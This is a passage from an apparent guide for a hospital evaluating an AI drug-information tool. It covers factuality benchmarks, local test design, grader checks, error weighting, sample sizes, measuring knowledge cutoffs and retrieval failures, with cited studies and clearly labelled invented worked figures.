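The best results have since improved a great deal. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a best net score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, a best accuracy of 68% for Claude Fable 5.1 and a lowest hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that it was wrong on 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Choosing between these two models is therefore much like choosing between models A and B. Gemini 4 Argon had a net score of at most 46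 and few wrong answers, so it must have been right on fewer than half of the questions.

A model with very little factual knowledge can also have a very low hallucination rate if it declines to answer. In early September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%. It belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and presumably declined nearly every question.

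The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54, but the questions changed in between, so the two scores are not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, as well as 600 that it had published. It then corrected some of the remaining questions and added new ones. It says that most models score lower as a result, although Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. The best score on the old version in September was 44, by GPT-6 Astra, and the rise from 4.8 to 44 in ten months is a fairer measure of progress.

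The questions are hard by design, so a hospital can't use these percentages to predict how often a model will be wrong about its ordinary questions. The results by subject may be more useful for drawing up a shortlist. When the benchmark launched, Grok 4 led in health, although Claude 4.1 Opus led overall.

### Tests on supplied documents

The hospital's tool can attach pages from guidelines, so its team also needs to know how often a model misstates a document it is given. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples, is one test of this. The best score at launch was 83.6%. An answer must be true to the document and detailed enough to satisfy the request, so a model cannot do well by writing very little.

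*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, scored 69.0% on grounding, with a 95% margin of error of 2.1 points. This is lower than the best score a year earlier because Google DeepMind (2025) had moved to a second version of the test. The leaderboard averages grounding with tests of recall, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 68.8 but scored only 46.1 on images. The image score would not matter to a hospital whose tool reads only text.

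Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents, runs another leaderboard on consistency with source material. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a second-hand copy of Vectara's results from May, gives a hallucination rate of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude had the lower rate on AA-Omniscience, but the difference here is small and the source is weak, so the reversal means little by itself.

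The contrast is larger in a test where models had to look for a figure that a long document did not contain. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* reports that GPT-5.5 avoided inventing the figure 98.1% of the time over 204 questions, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. So GPT-5.5, which usually guessed when it could not recall an answer, almost never made up a number when the document lacked one. These results are compatible because a model can search a document and find that a figure is absent, but it has no comparable way to search its own weights.

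Rankings also differ because each test combines different skills. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* assessed both factual errors and consistency with the context, and two versions of GPT-5 took the first two places among 37 models. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that GPT-5 came third on the FACTS average, with 61.8. On AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers, GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% gave it a net score of about −10.

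Developers publish factuality figures too, often in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. The developer chooses the questions, the instructions and whether the model may search the web, so figures from two companies' cards are comparable only if all of these match and the denominators are the same. OpenAI's error rate of 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA is a share of all questions. With Artificial Analysis's denominator, the same replies give a rate of 33%. For o4-mini, the two figures are 75% and 99%. Comparing the first model's 26% with the second model's 99% would suggest a gap of 73 points, but the gap is 49 points when both figures are shares of all questions.

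### Building a test from real questions

These tests can help the hospital choose two or three candidates, but none of them contains the hospital's own questions, guidelines or instructions to the model. The team should draw questions at random from several weeks of the tool's log, or from the pharmacists' record of enquiries if the tool is not yet in use. After removing patients' details, it should put the questions to the complete tool, using the documents and settings that clinicians will have. Questions that staff make up tend to be neater than real ones, which may misspell a drug or leave out the patient's weight. The team should keep questions that have no single answer, such as the one about methotrexate that doesn't name a disease, and count a request for the missing detail as the right reply.

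A random sample contains few rare questions, although these may be the ones on which the model does worst. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 weekly questions concern rare situations or recent changes, such as a child on dialysis or a drug approved this year. The team could test 600 ordinary questions and 400 rare or recent ones. If it found 24 errors in the first group and 56 in the second, the error rates would be 4% and 14%. Simply adding the groups together would give 80 errors in 1,000, or 8%, which is too high because the test contains far more rare questions than the wards ask. The team has to weight each rate by its share of real use:

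0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%

A random sample of 1,000 would have included only about 100 rare questions, giving a margin of about seven points either way on the 14%. With 400 rare questions, the margin is about 3.4 points. (All these figures are invented.) Knowing the date of each recent change also lets the team test where the model's knowledge ends.

Reference answers need as much care as the questions. Google DeepMind produced the 1,000-question SimpleQA Verified because the original SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers, favoured some topics and repeated similar questions. If 2% of the hospital's reference answers were wrong and the tool answered 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, about 19 correct answers could be marked wrong. That would raise the measured error rate from 5% to almost 7%. A pharmacist should write each reference answer from the drug's label or the current guideline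 before seeing the tool's reply, and note the document's date. The reference should also give the acceptable range of doses and any warning the reply must include, so that a reply about Biktarvy that leaves out the 18-hour limit is marked wrong.

The marking rules have to settle awkward cases in advance. In AA-Omniscience, a reply counts as not attempted if it admits ignorance and then names two candidates, one of which is right. A clinician might act on such a reply, so the hospital may prefer to mark any dose the reply mentions. The rules also have to be consistent. Jackson and colleagues' published rules require a number to be right to the last significant figure, yet one of their examples accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres.

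The team should set aside some of the test questions while it adjusts the tool. If staff rewrite the instructions until the tool answers every test question correctly, the score no longer predicts how well it will do on new questions.

### Checking the automatic grader

Pharmacists cannot mark thousands of replies every time the model changes, so the team may want a language model to do most of the marking. Jackson and colleagues chose their grader because it agreed with human markers more closely than the three alternatives they tried. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader on AA-Omniscience and two other tests, also choosing it for its agreement with people. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points in a release that also updated another test. A team that changes its grader should therefore re-mark some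 old replies with the new one, or it may mistake the effect of the new grader for an improvement in the tool.

High agreement can hide serious mistakes when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are wrong. The grader catches 40 of them but also marks 19 of the 950 right replies as wrong. It agrees with the pharmacists on 97.1% of replies, yet it passes ten wrong ones, and about a third of the 59 errors it reports are not errors. If the team knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the total:

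true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the reported rate is 5.9%, the false alarm rate is 19/950, or 2%, and the detection rate is 40/50, or 80%, so the corrected error rate is (5.9 − 2)/(80 − 2) = 5%. To estimate how often the grader raises false alarms and misses errors, pharmacists should check every reply it rejects and a random sample of those it passes. The sample has to be fairly large, because with ten errors among 941 passed replies, a sample of 300 would contain only about three.

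A grader may also favour replies from models in its own family. Artificial Analysis uses graders from three developers to reduce this bias in one of its tests of office work.

### Weighting errors by harm

A simple count of errors gives a wrong tablet colour the same weight as a tenfold overdose. One remedy is to make certain errors disqualifying. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives a model no credit for a task if its work contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

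The hospital can use a finer scale that weights errors by how dangerous they are. Suppose one version of its tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 questions, two of them dangerous, while another makes 30 errors, ten of them dangerous. If one dangerous error counts as much as w minor ones, the first version scores 48 + 2w and the second 20 + 10w, where lower is better. The first version is better if w is above 3.5, and few pharmacists would give an overdose a lower weight than that. The pharmacists should agree on w before they see the results, and rate each error without knowing which version produced it. The hospital should report the number of dangerous errors alongside the weighted total, since another hospital might reasonably choose a different w.

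### How many questions to test

A test that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, or ten wrong answers a week at the hospital, a test of 300 cases still has about a 5% chance of finding none. When a test finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. This matters most for dangerous errors. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a test of 300 questions will find no dangerous answers about 74% of the time.

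When a test does find errors, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 50 errors in 1,000 cases, p is 0.05 and the margin is 1.4 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be from 3.6% to 6.4%, or 36 to 64 wrong answers a week at the hospital. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

Comparing two versions of the tool usually takes more questions. If the two versions answered different questions, the team would need about 6,700 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%. The team can use fewer if it gives both versions the same questions, because then only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison.

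Results for a single subject are based on even fewer questions. Jackson and colleagues released 600 of their original questions and warned that these are too few for conclusions about any one domain. A score of 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. A hospital with only 100 questions about children's doses can expect similarly rough figures for that group.

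These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. A model's answers to twenty wordings of one question about a drug will tend to be right or wrong together, so the team may learn little more from them than from a single answer. A test of 1,000 questions about 50 drugs can therefore have a much wider margin of error than the formulas give, and the team should report both the number of drugs and the number of questions.

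## Finding where a model's knowledge ends

The hospital's hypothetical 5% error rate combined a 4% rate on ordinary questions with a 14% rate on rare or recent ones. To see how much of the 14% comes from outdated knowledge, the team has to find where the model's knowledge ends in each subject.

### An approval that expired

On 13 April 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2021) granted accelerated approval to sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it runs a further trial. In its further trial, sacituzumab govitecan did not significantly lengthen survival compared with chemotherapy. OncLive's *Gilead to Withdraw US Indication for Sacituzumab Govitecan in Metastatic Urothelial Cancer* reports a higher rate of fatal side effects among patients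 on the drug, mostly early in treatment and linked to a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells. On 18 October 2024, the manufacturer announced that it would give up the approval for this use, according to The ASCO Post's *Accelerated Approval for Bladder Cancer Drug to Be Withdrawn After Negative Trial* (2024). The FDA announced the final withdrawal on 22 November.

A model whose training data ends in September 2024 can reproduce that data perfectly and still recommend a treatment that has since lost its approval. A model with data up to August 2025 could have learned of the withdrawal, but the approval had lasted 43 months and the withdrawal was only nine months old, so the older status probably appears in far more of its training text. The title of the FDA's web page still announces the approval. A notice above the original text reports the withdrawal, but copies of the page from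 before November 2024 lack that notice. The drug is also still approved for other uses, so "yes, it is approved" is correct only for some patients.

### What a stated cutoff means

*Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models develop research ideas, lists cutoffs from developers' documentation. They are August 2025 for GPT-5.4, July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 2025 for Gemma-4-31B. In November 2026, GPT-5.4's training data is about 15 months old. For some models, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the developer gives no date.

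A stated cutoff can refer to the end of a model's reliable knowledge or the end of its training data. *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge by month, notes that Anthropic gave both dates for one of its 2025 models: February 2025 for general and reliable knowledge, and July 2025 for the full training data. A team that copied only the later date would overestimate the model's reliable knowledge by five months. For both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the month in which financial accuracy fell matched the reliable-knowledge date.

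A model's knowledge can also extend past the stated date. According to its public summary, DeepSeek collected some of the data for DeepSeek-V4-Flash no later than about May 2025. *Re-Search* cites an estimate from *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) that the model's knowledge ends in July 2025. *HindsightBench* repeatedly asks a model for dated economic outcomes and looks for the month when it stops recalling them.

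### Why accuracy can fall before the cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years. In the month after a new guideline appears, there may be only the guideline itself and a few news items. Reviews, lectures and textbooks follow later, so training data that ends soon after the change doesn't include them. The previous guideline also remains on thousands of pages that nobody has updated.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the effect. It used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

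perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Suppose a researcher tests a model with data up to 2024 on yearly versions of a page about one drug. If perplexity is lowest on the 2021 version, the model's effective cutoff for that page is closer to 2021 than to 2024. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatches that Cheng and colleagues found to outdated pages in web crawls and failures to remove duplicates. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so Cheng and colleagues could apply it only to open models.

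The clearest medical evidence comes from Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, used a language model to find recommendations that had changed, and had another model check them. The resulting 721 multiple-choice questions each offer the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

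GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and one of the other wrong answers 2.9%. So about 84% of its wrong choices were outdated recommendations. If it had chosen among the wrong answers at random, a third would have been. Across the 14 models, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer. The decline began well before the cutoff, and there was no sharp drop at the cutoff.

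Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training data, but they did not test this. Their questions are also spread over almost 20 years of guidelines and grouped by year, which makes a sudden drop within a few months hard to see.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) did find sudden drops in performance on forecasting questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (0 is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. Human forecasters scored almost the same on questions from before and after the cutoffs (0.232 and 0.243), so the later questions were not simply harder. These results are compatible with those on guidelines if the outcome of a public event reaches many web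 pages within days, while a changed recommendation takes years to spread. That seems likely, but nobody has tested both kinds of question on the same models in the same way.

Knowledge also goes out of date faster in some subjects than in others. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on an older cancer-treatment benchmark. Liver-cancer guidance had not changed since the benchmark was published, but lung-cancer guidance had changed so much that most of the lung answer key was out of date. Training the model on current guidelines raised its score from 63% to 82% on the liver questions but lowered it from 33% to 23% on the lung questions. On a separate test of lung-cancer staging with current answers, the same training raised accuracy from 45% to 58%. Judged by the old lung-cancer key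 alone, the update would have looked harmful.

### Locating the drop from outside

A hospital that rents its model usually can't compute perplexity, but it can ask the model questions. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known before the event, or about seven a week. Each model had to answer briefly or reply "I don't know". Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human markers on a sample of 500 questions.

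A program then put the scores in date order and looked for changepoints, dates at which the average shifts abruptly. It tried different ways of dividing the series into segments, measured how far the scores in each segment were from the segment's average, and added a penalty for each extra segment so that random variation would not produce dozens of them. This method does not require knowing the number of drops in advance.

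Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024 and then fell, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 declined in two steps. Its average was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 up to December 2024 and 0.05 after that, with a stated cutoff of January 2025. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues give for it. (The list in *Re-Search* gives June 2024 for the same model, so even copies of a developer's date can disagree.)

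They suggest that early steps such as Claude's may reflect separate phases of training. But 13 models from nine developers have a changepoint in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. The news questions may have become harder at that point, or the web data that many companies use may be sparser from then on. Grok-4 doesn't show this step, which is some evidence against the questions having become harder. The late drops are more convincing because they differ between models and mostly fall near the stated dates.

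Refusals complicate the estimate because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events that were in its training data. Automatic grading also adds some noise. For example, the boxer George Foreman died in March 2025, but if a model says he is alive, an automatic grader may accept the answer as reasonable for a model with older data.

### Asking the model what it knows

Asking a model for its cutoff takes much less work than measuring it, but the answer can be wrong. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o return the date their developers state, while gpt-oss-120b returns September 2021, two years before its accuracy drops and almost three years before its stated cutoff.

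A more careful method is to test models on individual facts. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, assembled 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. They first asked each model to choose the right value from a short list. A separate question listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with an admission of not knowing.

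Many such facts are easy to guess. For 47% of the numerical ones, repeating the previous month's value was enough to be right, so Qian and colleagues excluded these when measuring accuracy. On interest rates, "unchanged" was right in 78% of months, so they gave rises, cuts and no change equal weight. This left 1,340 facts, on which random guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

GPT-5 was right on 76% of those 1,340 facts, but the share for which it chose an "I know" option works out at only about 45%, compared with 38% for the full set. For example, it marked Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as unknown, then guessed the correct price to the cent from the options.

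Finding where a model's knowledge ends matters most for financial backtesting, in which a bank tests a forecasting method on past data. If the model has already learned the outcomes, the test measures recall instead of forecasting skill. A common precaution is to keep only the facts that the model labels as unknown. This precaution fails because GPT-5 was right on 75% of such facts from the period its knowledge covers, compared with 33% of those from after that period.

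Another precaution is to tell the model to answer as if on a past date. This cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% and left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 76% and 75%. GPT-5 labelled nearly all of its answers within that period as predictions, and 82% of those were right, compared with 39% of its answers after the period. A bank that backtested over the earlier years might therefore expect about twice the accuracy it would get on new data.

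Better wording helps a little. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told three models to ignore everything after a given date, then asked questions whose answers depended indirectly on later events. The plain instruction worked in 39–62% of cases, depending on the model. The best variants of a prompt that made the model first restate the date and recall relevant earlier facts worked in 59–71%.

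A hospital has the opposite worry, that the model will claim knowledge it does not have. The same results are more reassuring on this point, at least for the stronger models. On facts from after its measured cutoff, GPT-5 chose "I do not know" essentially every time, GPT-4o 97% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 78%. Llama's accuracy on these financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, and its stated cutoff is December 2023. A stated cutoff that is too late is safe for a backtest, because the bank only discards some usable years, but it is dangerous for a hospital, which may rely on knowledge the model does not have.

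A model's apparent cutoff can also vary widely by subject. Pęzik and colleagues put Llama's last drop on news questions in September 2023, more than two years after the drop on financial figures. Part of that difference may come from the methods, but a team shouldn't assume that one date covers both subjects.

The hospital also can't rely on the model to identify when a recommendation was valid. Guan and colleagues showed models an old and a new recommendation and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each one was current. GPT-5 dated the change correctly in about 4% of cases, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78%.

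### Whether low confidence reveals an outdated answer

A model that invents an answer may spread its probability over many candidates. An outdated answer, however, may have appeared often in the training data, and the model can repeat it with high confidence.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for telling facts that had changed since training from facts that had not. It used six small open models and 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on internal signs of correctness ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 49–57% of the time on average, where 50% is chance. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity specifically to detect changed facts did so 83–95% of the time.

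They conclude that existing methods cannot detect outdated knowledge at all, which seems too strong if the aim is to catch wrong answers. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread, averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented ones. Flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated answers, while flagging a fifth of answers at random would have missed 80%. Entropy therefore helps somewhat, but the model was more confident in 31% of the outdated answers than in the typical correct one.

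The classifier's success is puzzling because a model's weights cannot record a change that happened after training. Elbadry and colleagues think the signal reflects competition between several possible holders of a post, which would make it more a sign that a fact can change than that it has changed. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital renting a model does not have, and nobody has shown that it works for drug doses.

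### What no training date can supply

Even a model trained yesterday would lack some of the information a hospital ward needs. It has no clock, so it can only infer today's date unless the software includes it in the input. It does not have this morning's potassium result for the patient in bed 12, the current price of a drug, or the number of vials in the pharmacy. If a manufacturer is recalling batches this afternoon, the list may change between two questions.

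Giving the model the date solves only the first of these problems. The model can then calculate that 15 months have passed since its cutoff, but it still has no information about what happened during that time.

In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, models varied widely in how often they declined to answer questions about events after their cutoff. When told not to speculate, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, but gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and the small Gemma 3-4B only 13%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

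Many of those questions also contained a date, which made them easier to recognise as recent, but questions on a ward seldom contain one. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. Nothing in the question suggested that the answer had recently changed. The model relied on less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt that they were current, although the European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024.

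### A test by quarter

The hospital can estimate the model's effective cutoffs itself with a few hundred questions. The team chooses subjects that may have different cutoffs, such as new drug approvals and revised guidelines. For each subject, it collects about 50 facts from every recent quarter, each with the date it became public, and a comparison set from several years earlier. It should choose facts that changed, such as a revised dose, because a model with outdated knowledge would still answer correctly if the dose had stayed the same.

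The team then asks the questions with web access and document search switched off, so that the results reflect only the model's parametric knowledge. It records correct answers, outdated answers, other wrong answers and "I don't know" separately, because a fall in accuracy is much less dangerous if the model answers "I don't know" than if it gives outdated recommendations.

To locate the drop, the team can use the rule from Qian and colleagues:

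threshold = C + ½ × (B − C)

where B is the accuracy on the older comparison set and C is the accuracy of random guessing. The effective cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. Suppose the questions have four options, so that C is 25%, and the model scores 85% on older approvals and 75% on older guidelines. The thresholds are then 55% and 50%. (All the figures here and in the table are invented, and each average covers the quarter and the one before it.)

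| Quarter | New approvals | Two-quarter average | Revised guidelines | Two-quarter average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 | 84% | – | 70% | – |
| 2024 Q2 | 82% | 83% | 64% | 67% |
| 2024 Q3 | 80% | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| 2024 Q4 | 78% | 79% | 42% | 49% |
| 2025 Q1 | 60% | 69% | 38% | 40% |
| 2025 Q2 | 34% | 47% | 32% | 35% |
| 2025 Q3 | 28% | 31% | 30% | 31% |

The effective cutoff is the first quarter of 2025 for approvals and the third quarter of 2024 for guidelines. In a plot by quarter, the line for approvals would fall abruptly, while the line for guidelines would fall gradually.

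The rule finds the point at which the model has lost half its advantage over guessing, which is far too late for a safety limit. In the third quarter of 2024, the model was already wrong or abstaining on 44% of the guideline questions. The hospital should choose the lowest accuracy it can accept and supply documents for everything newer than the last quarter in which the model reached that level. When accuracy declines gradually, the choice of threshold can move the date by many months. When Qian and colleagues relaxed their thresholds, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six.

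Each two-quarter average rests on only 100 questions, so a five-point dip is weak evidence of a cutoff. If a model does no better than guessing even on the older facts, its effective cutoff is undefined, which is why *HindsightBench* reports none for three small models. The team should also give the same questions to a second model with a different stated cutoff. If both models' scores drop in the same quarter, the questions from that quarter are probably harder. The team has to rerun the whole test whenever the developer changes the model.

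### How old the answers become

The age of a model's knowledge is the time between its effective cutoff and the date of the question. If the training data ends in January, the developer releases the model in June and a hospital uses it for the following year, the model's knowledge is 5 months old on the first day and 17 months old on the last. If the effective cutoff for guidelines is six months before the stated one, the range becomes 11 to 23 months. The delay before release can be longer than in this example. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, 13 months after the stated cutoff in *LLMLagBench* and 23 months after the measured drop.

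Age does harm only where facts change. If a share m of the correct answers changes each month, the share that has changed after t months is

1 − (1 − m)ᵗ

Suppose m is 0.2% for the hospital's mix of questions (an invented rate). After 5 months about 1% of the correct answers have changed, and after 17 months about 3.3%. At 1,000 questions a week, the model's training data has the wrong answer or no answer for about 10 questions a week at the start of the year and 33 at the end. For a subject in which 2% of the answers change each month, the shares are about 10% and 29%. The hospital may be able to keep the same model all year for questions about long-established antibiotics, but questions about cancer treatment need current documents from the first day.

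## Supplying current information and checking that it is used

Supplying current documents can greatly improve a model's answers, as it did in the hepatitis B test. But even with the new guideline in the input, GPT-4's answers disagreed with the guideline in 9% of cases, so a team that supplies documents also has to check that the answers agree with them.

In retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system decides whether to search, writes a query and receives a list of results. It selects and reads some of them, reconciles them with what the model learned in training, and writes an answer with citations. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) show how this can fail in *Retrieved but Not Read*. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced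 him on 1 March, but the model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and replied yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website.

Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, including 62 from FDA drug labels. They ran Luna with its own web search, then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten saved search results for each fact. With these results, the models judged claims correctly 27 to 42 percentage points more often than from memory. When they answered open questions, they were right 86–95% of the time.

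In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) chose 144 harder questions about fast-changing subjects. GPT-5.4, the best of 13 models, answered 49% of them correctly without search and 70% with it.

### Finding the step that failed

To find which step caused a wrong answer, Hu and colleagues rerun the question under different conditions. They first check whether the search results contain the information needed. If not, a language model judges whether the queries were for that information. If they were, the search engine failed; if not, the queries were at fault. The researchers then give the model being tested only the pages it needs. If it still answers wrongly, it has misread them. If it answers correctly, they put the other search results back, and a wrong answer now means that those results misled it.

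GPT-5.4 made an error after retrieval in 89% of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all of its failures. The query or the search was at fault in 28% and 23% of failures, respectively (a failure can involve errors at both stages). These shares are rough because the published percentages and significance tests are consistent with samples of only 18 and 26 failures, but errors after retrieval were more common in both models. Hu and colleagues also excluded apparent failures in which the reference answer was wrong, usually because the fact had changed after the answer was written.

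A hospital can use the same method on its own test questions, because the pharmacist who wrote the reference answer has already identified the page the tool needs.

### Deciding to search and writing the query

A model that decides when to search will sometimes answer from memory instead. Walters and colleagues cite a study by Kale in which four models searched for 88–94% of the questions that needed it. In their own test, Luna searched every time, but each prompt gave the current date, and many questions were about things that obviously change, such as which club a footballer plays for. The wording of a question about a blood lead limit doesn't show that the answer may have changed. A missed search appears in the tool's log as an answer with no search before it. The hospital can prevent missed searches by having the software search before every answer.

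A search can fail because the query is too vague or contains the wrong date. In 2026, a model whose training data ends in August 2025 might add "2025" to a search for the latest dosing guideline and get last year's version. Someone reading the log should check that each query includes the drug, the patient group and, where it matters, the correct year.

The choice of search tool makes a large difference to accuracy. With OpenAI's own search, GPT-5.4 answered 70% of Hu and colleagues' questions correctly. With three other search tools, it answered 36–43% correctly, which is worse than its 49% without search. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved with all four tools. A hospital that changes its search tool should therefore repeat its tests, even if the model stays the same.

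### Selecting and dating sources

Search results may not include the page with the answer. When Walters and colleagues collected results with Brave Search, the right page was outside the top ten for 62 of 223 facts, so they inserted it. Their accuracy figures for the saved results are therefore somewhat higher than an ordinary search with the same engine would give.

A model that is given the right page still has to choose it over others. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4-mini the correct pages along with different kinds of misleading ones.

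| Pages added to the correct ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and pages with invented claims | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone did fairly little damage, because a model can often succeed by choosing the newest page. That rule fails when a newer page is about something else. In a hospital, a new guideline for children could lead the model to discard an older but still valid guideline for adults.

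The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the addresses of correct and unreliable pages lowered it by 23.6 points. This reliance is a weakness on the open web, where anyone can put a new date on an old article. It is more useful in the hospital's own document store, where staff control the labels and can mark each page with its version, patient group and status. The PayPal article shows that a trustworthy address does not guarantee current information, and the FDA page whose title still announces a withdrawn cancer approval could mislead a model in the same way.

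Hu and colleagues also had the model judge each page before answering. When the pages included false ones with visible addresses, this raised accuracy from 43% to 58%. With only outdated pages, it lowered accuracy from 65% to 63%. The extra step therefore seems more useful for web search than for a store of documents that pharmacists have already checked.

### Reading the page

A search engine returns a title, an address and a short extract, or snippet, for each result. When Luna used its own web search, it answered from snippets alone 54% of the time. When the models were given the saved results, they answered from snippets alone in 3% to 76% of cases.

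Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the models, because the figures pool all seven configurations and the smallest model opened pages least often. A more direct test used 50 athletes who had recently changed clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page in the search results, it accepted the old club in 14 of 50 cases, all without opening a page. It never accepted the old club when the researchers put the page into the prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b still did so in 8 of 49 cases with the page in the prompt, down from 16 of 49 when it had to find the page itself.

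Search snippets are especially inadequate for drug information. They contained the current fact for 39 of 43 recent deaths but only 5 of 62 drug label changes, where the answer tends to be inside a long section. The hospital's software should fetch the relevant label section and put it in the model's input. If the log shows search results but no opened page, the answer needs checking even if the citation looks right.

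### When the evidence contradicts what the model learned

A model can have the right page in its input and still repeat what it learned in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, suggests that this may happen because the training data contains far more text about a general rule than about the exception that applies.

Walters and colleagues looked for this conflict inside three open models. Their prompts wrongly stated that a player was still at his old club, and one version added his current Wikipedia page. They estimated how strongly each layer of the network favoured each club. When qwen3-8b answered wrongly, its upper layers favoured the new club at first, but the last few favoured the old one. The page had influenced the model, though not enough to change the answer. Walters and colleagues did not intervene in the network,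 so they cannot say what caused the reversal. The false statement in the prompt may also have contributed, as it might when a clinician writes "the dose is still 500 mg, isn't it?"

In a related test, the models had to check short lists of facts about a drug or a person, each list containing one outdated line. Repeating the full question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures, a useful improvement for such a simple change.

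*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest medical results. Its test, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes in recommendations between successive versions of clinical guidelines. For each change, 14 models received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then wrote a current recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the revision.

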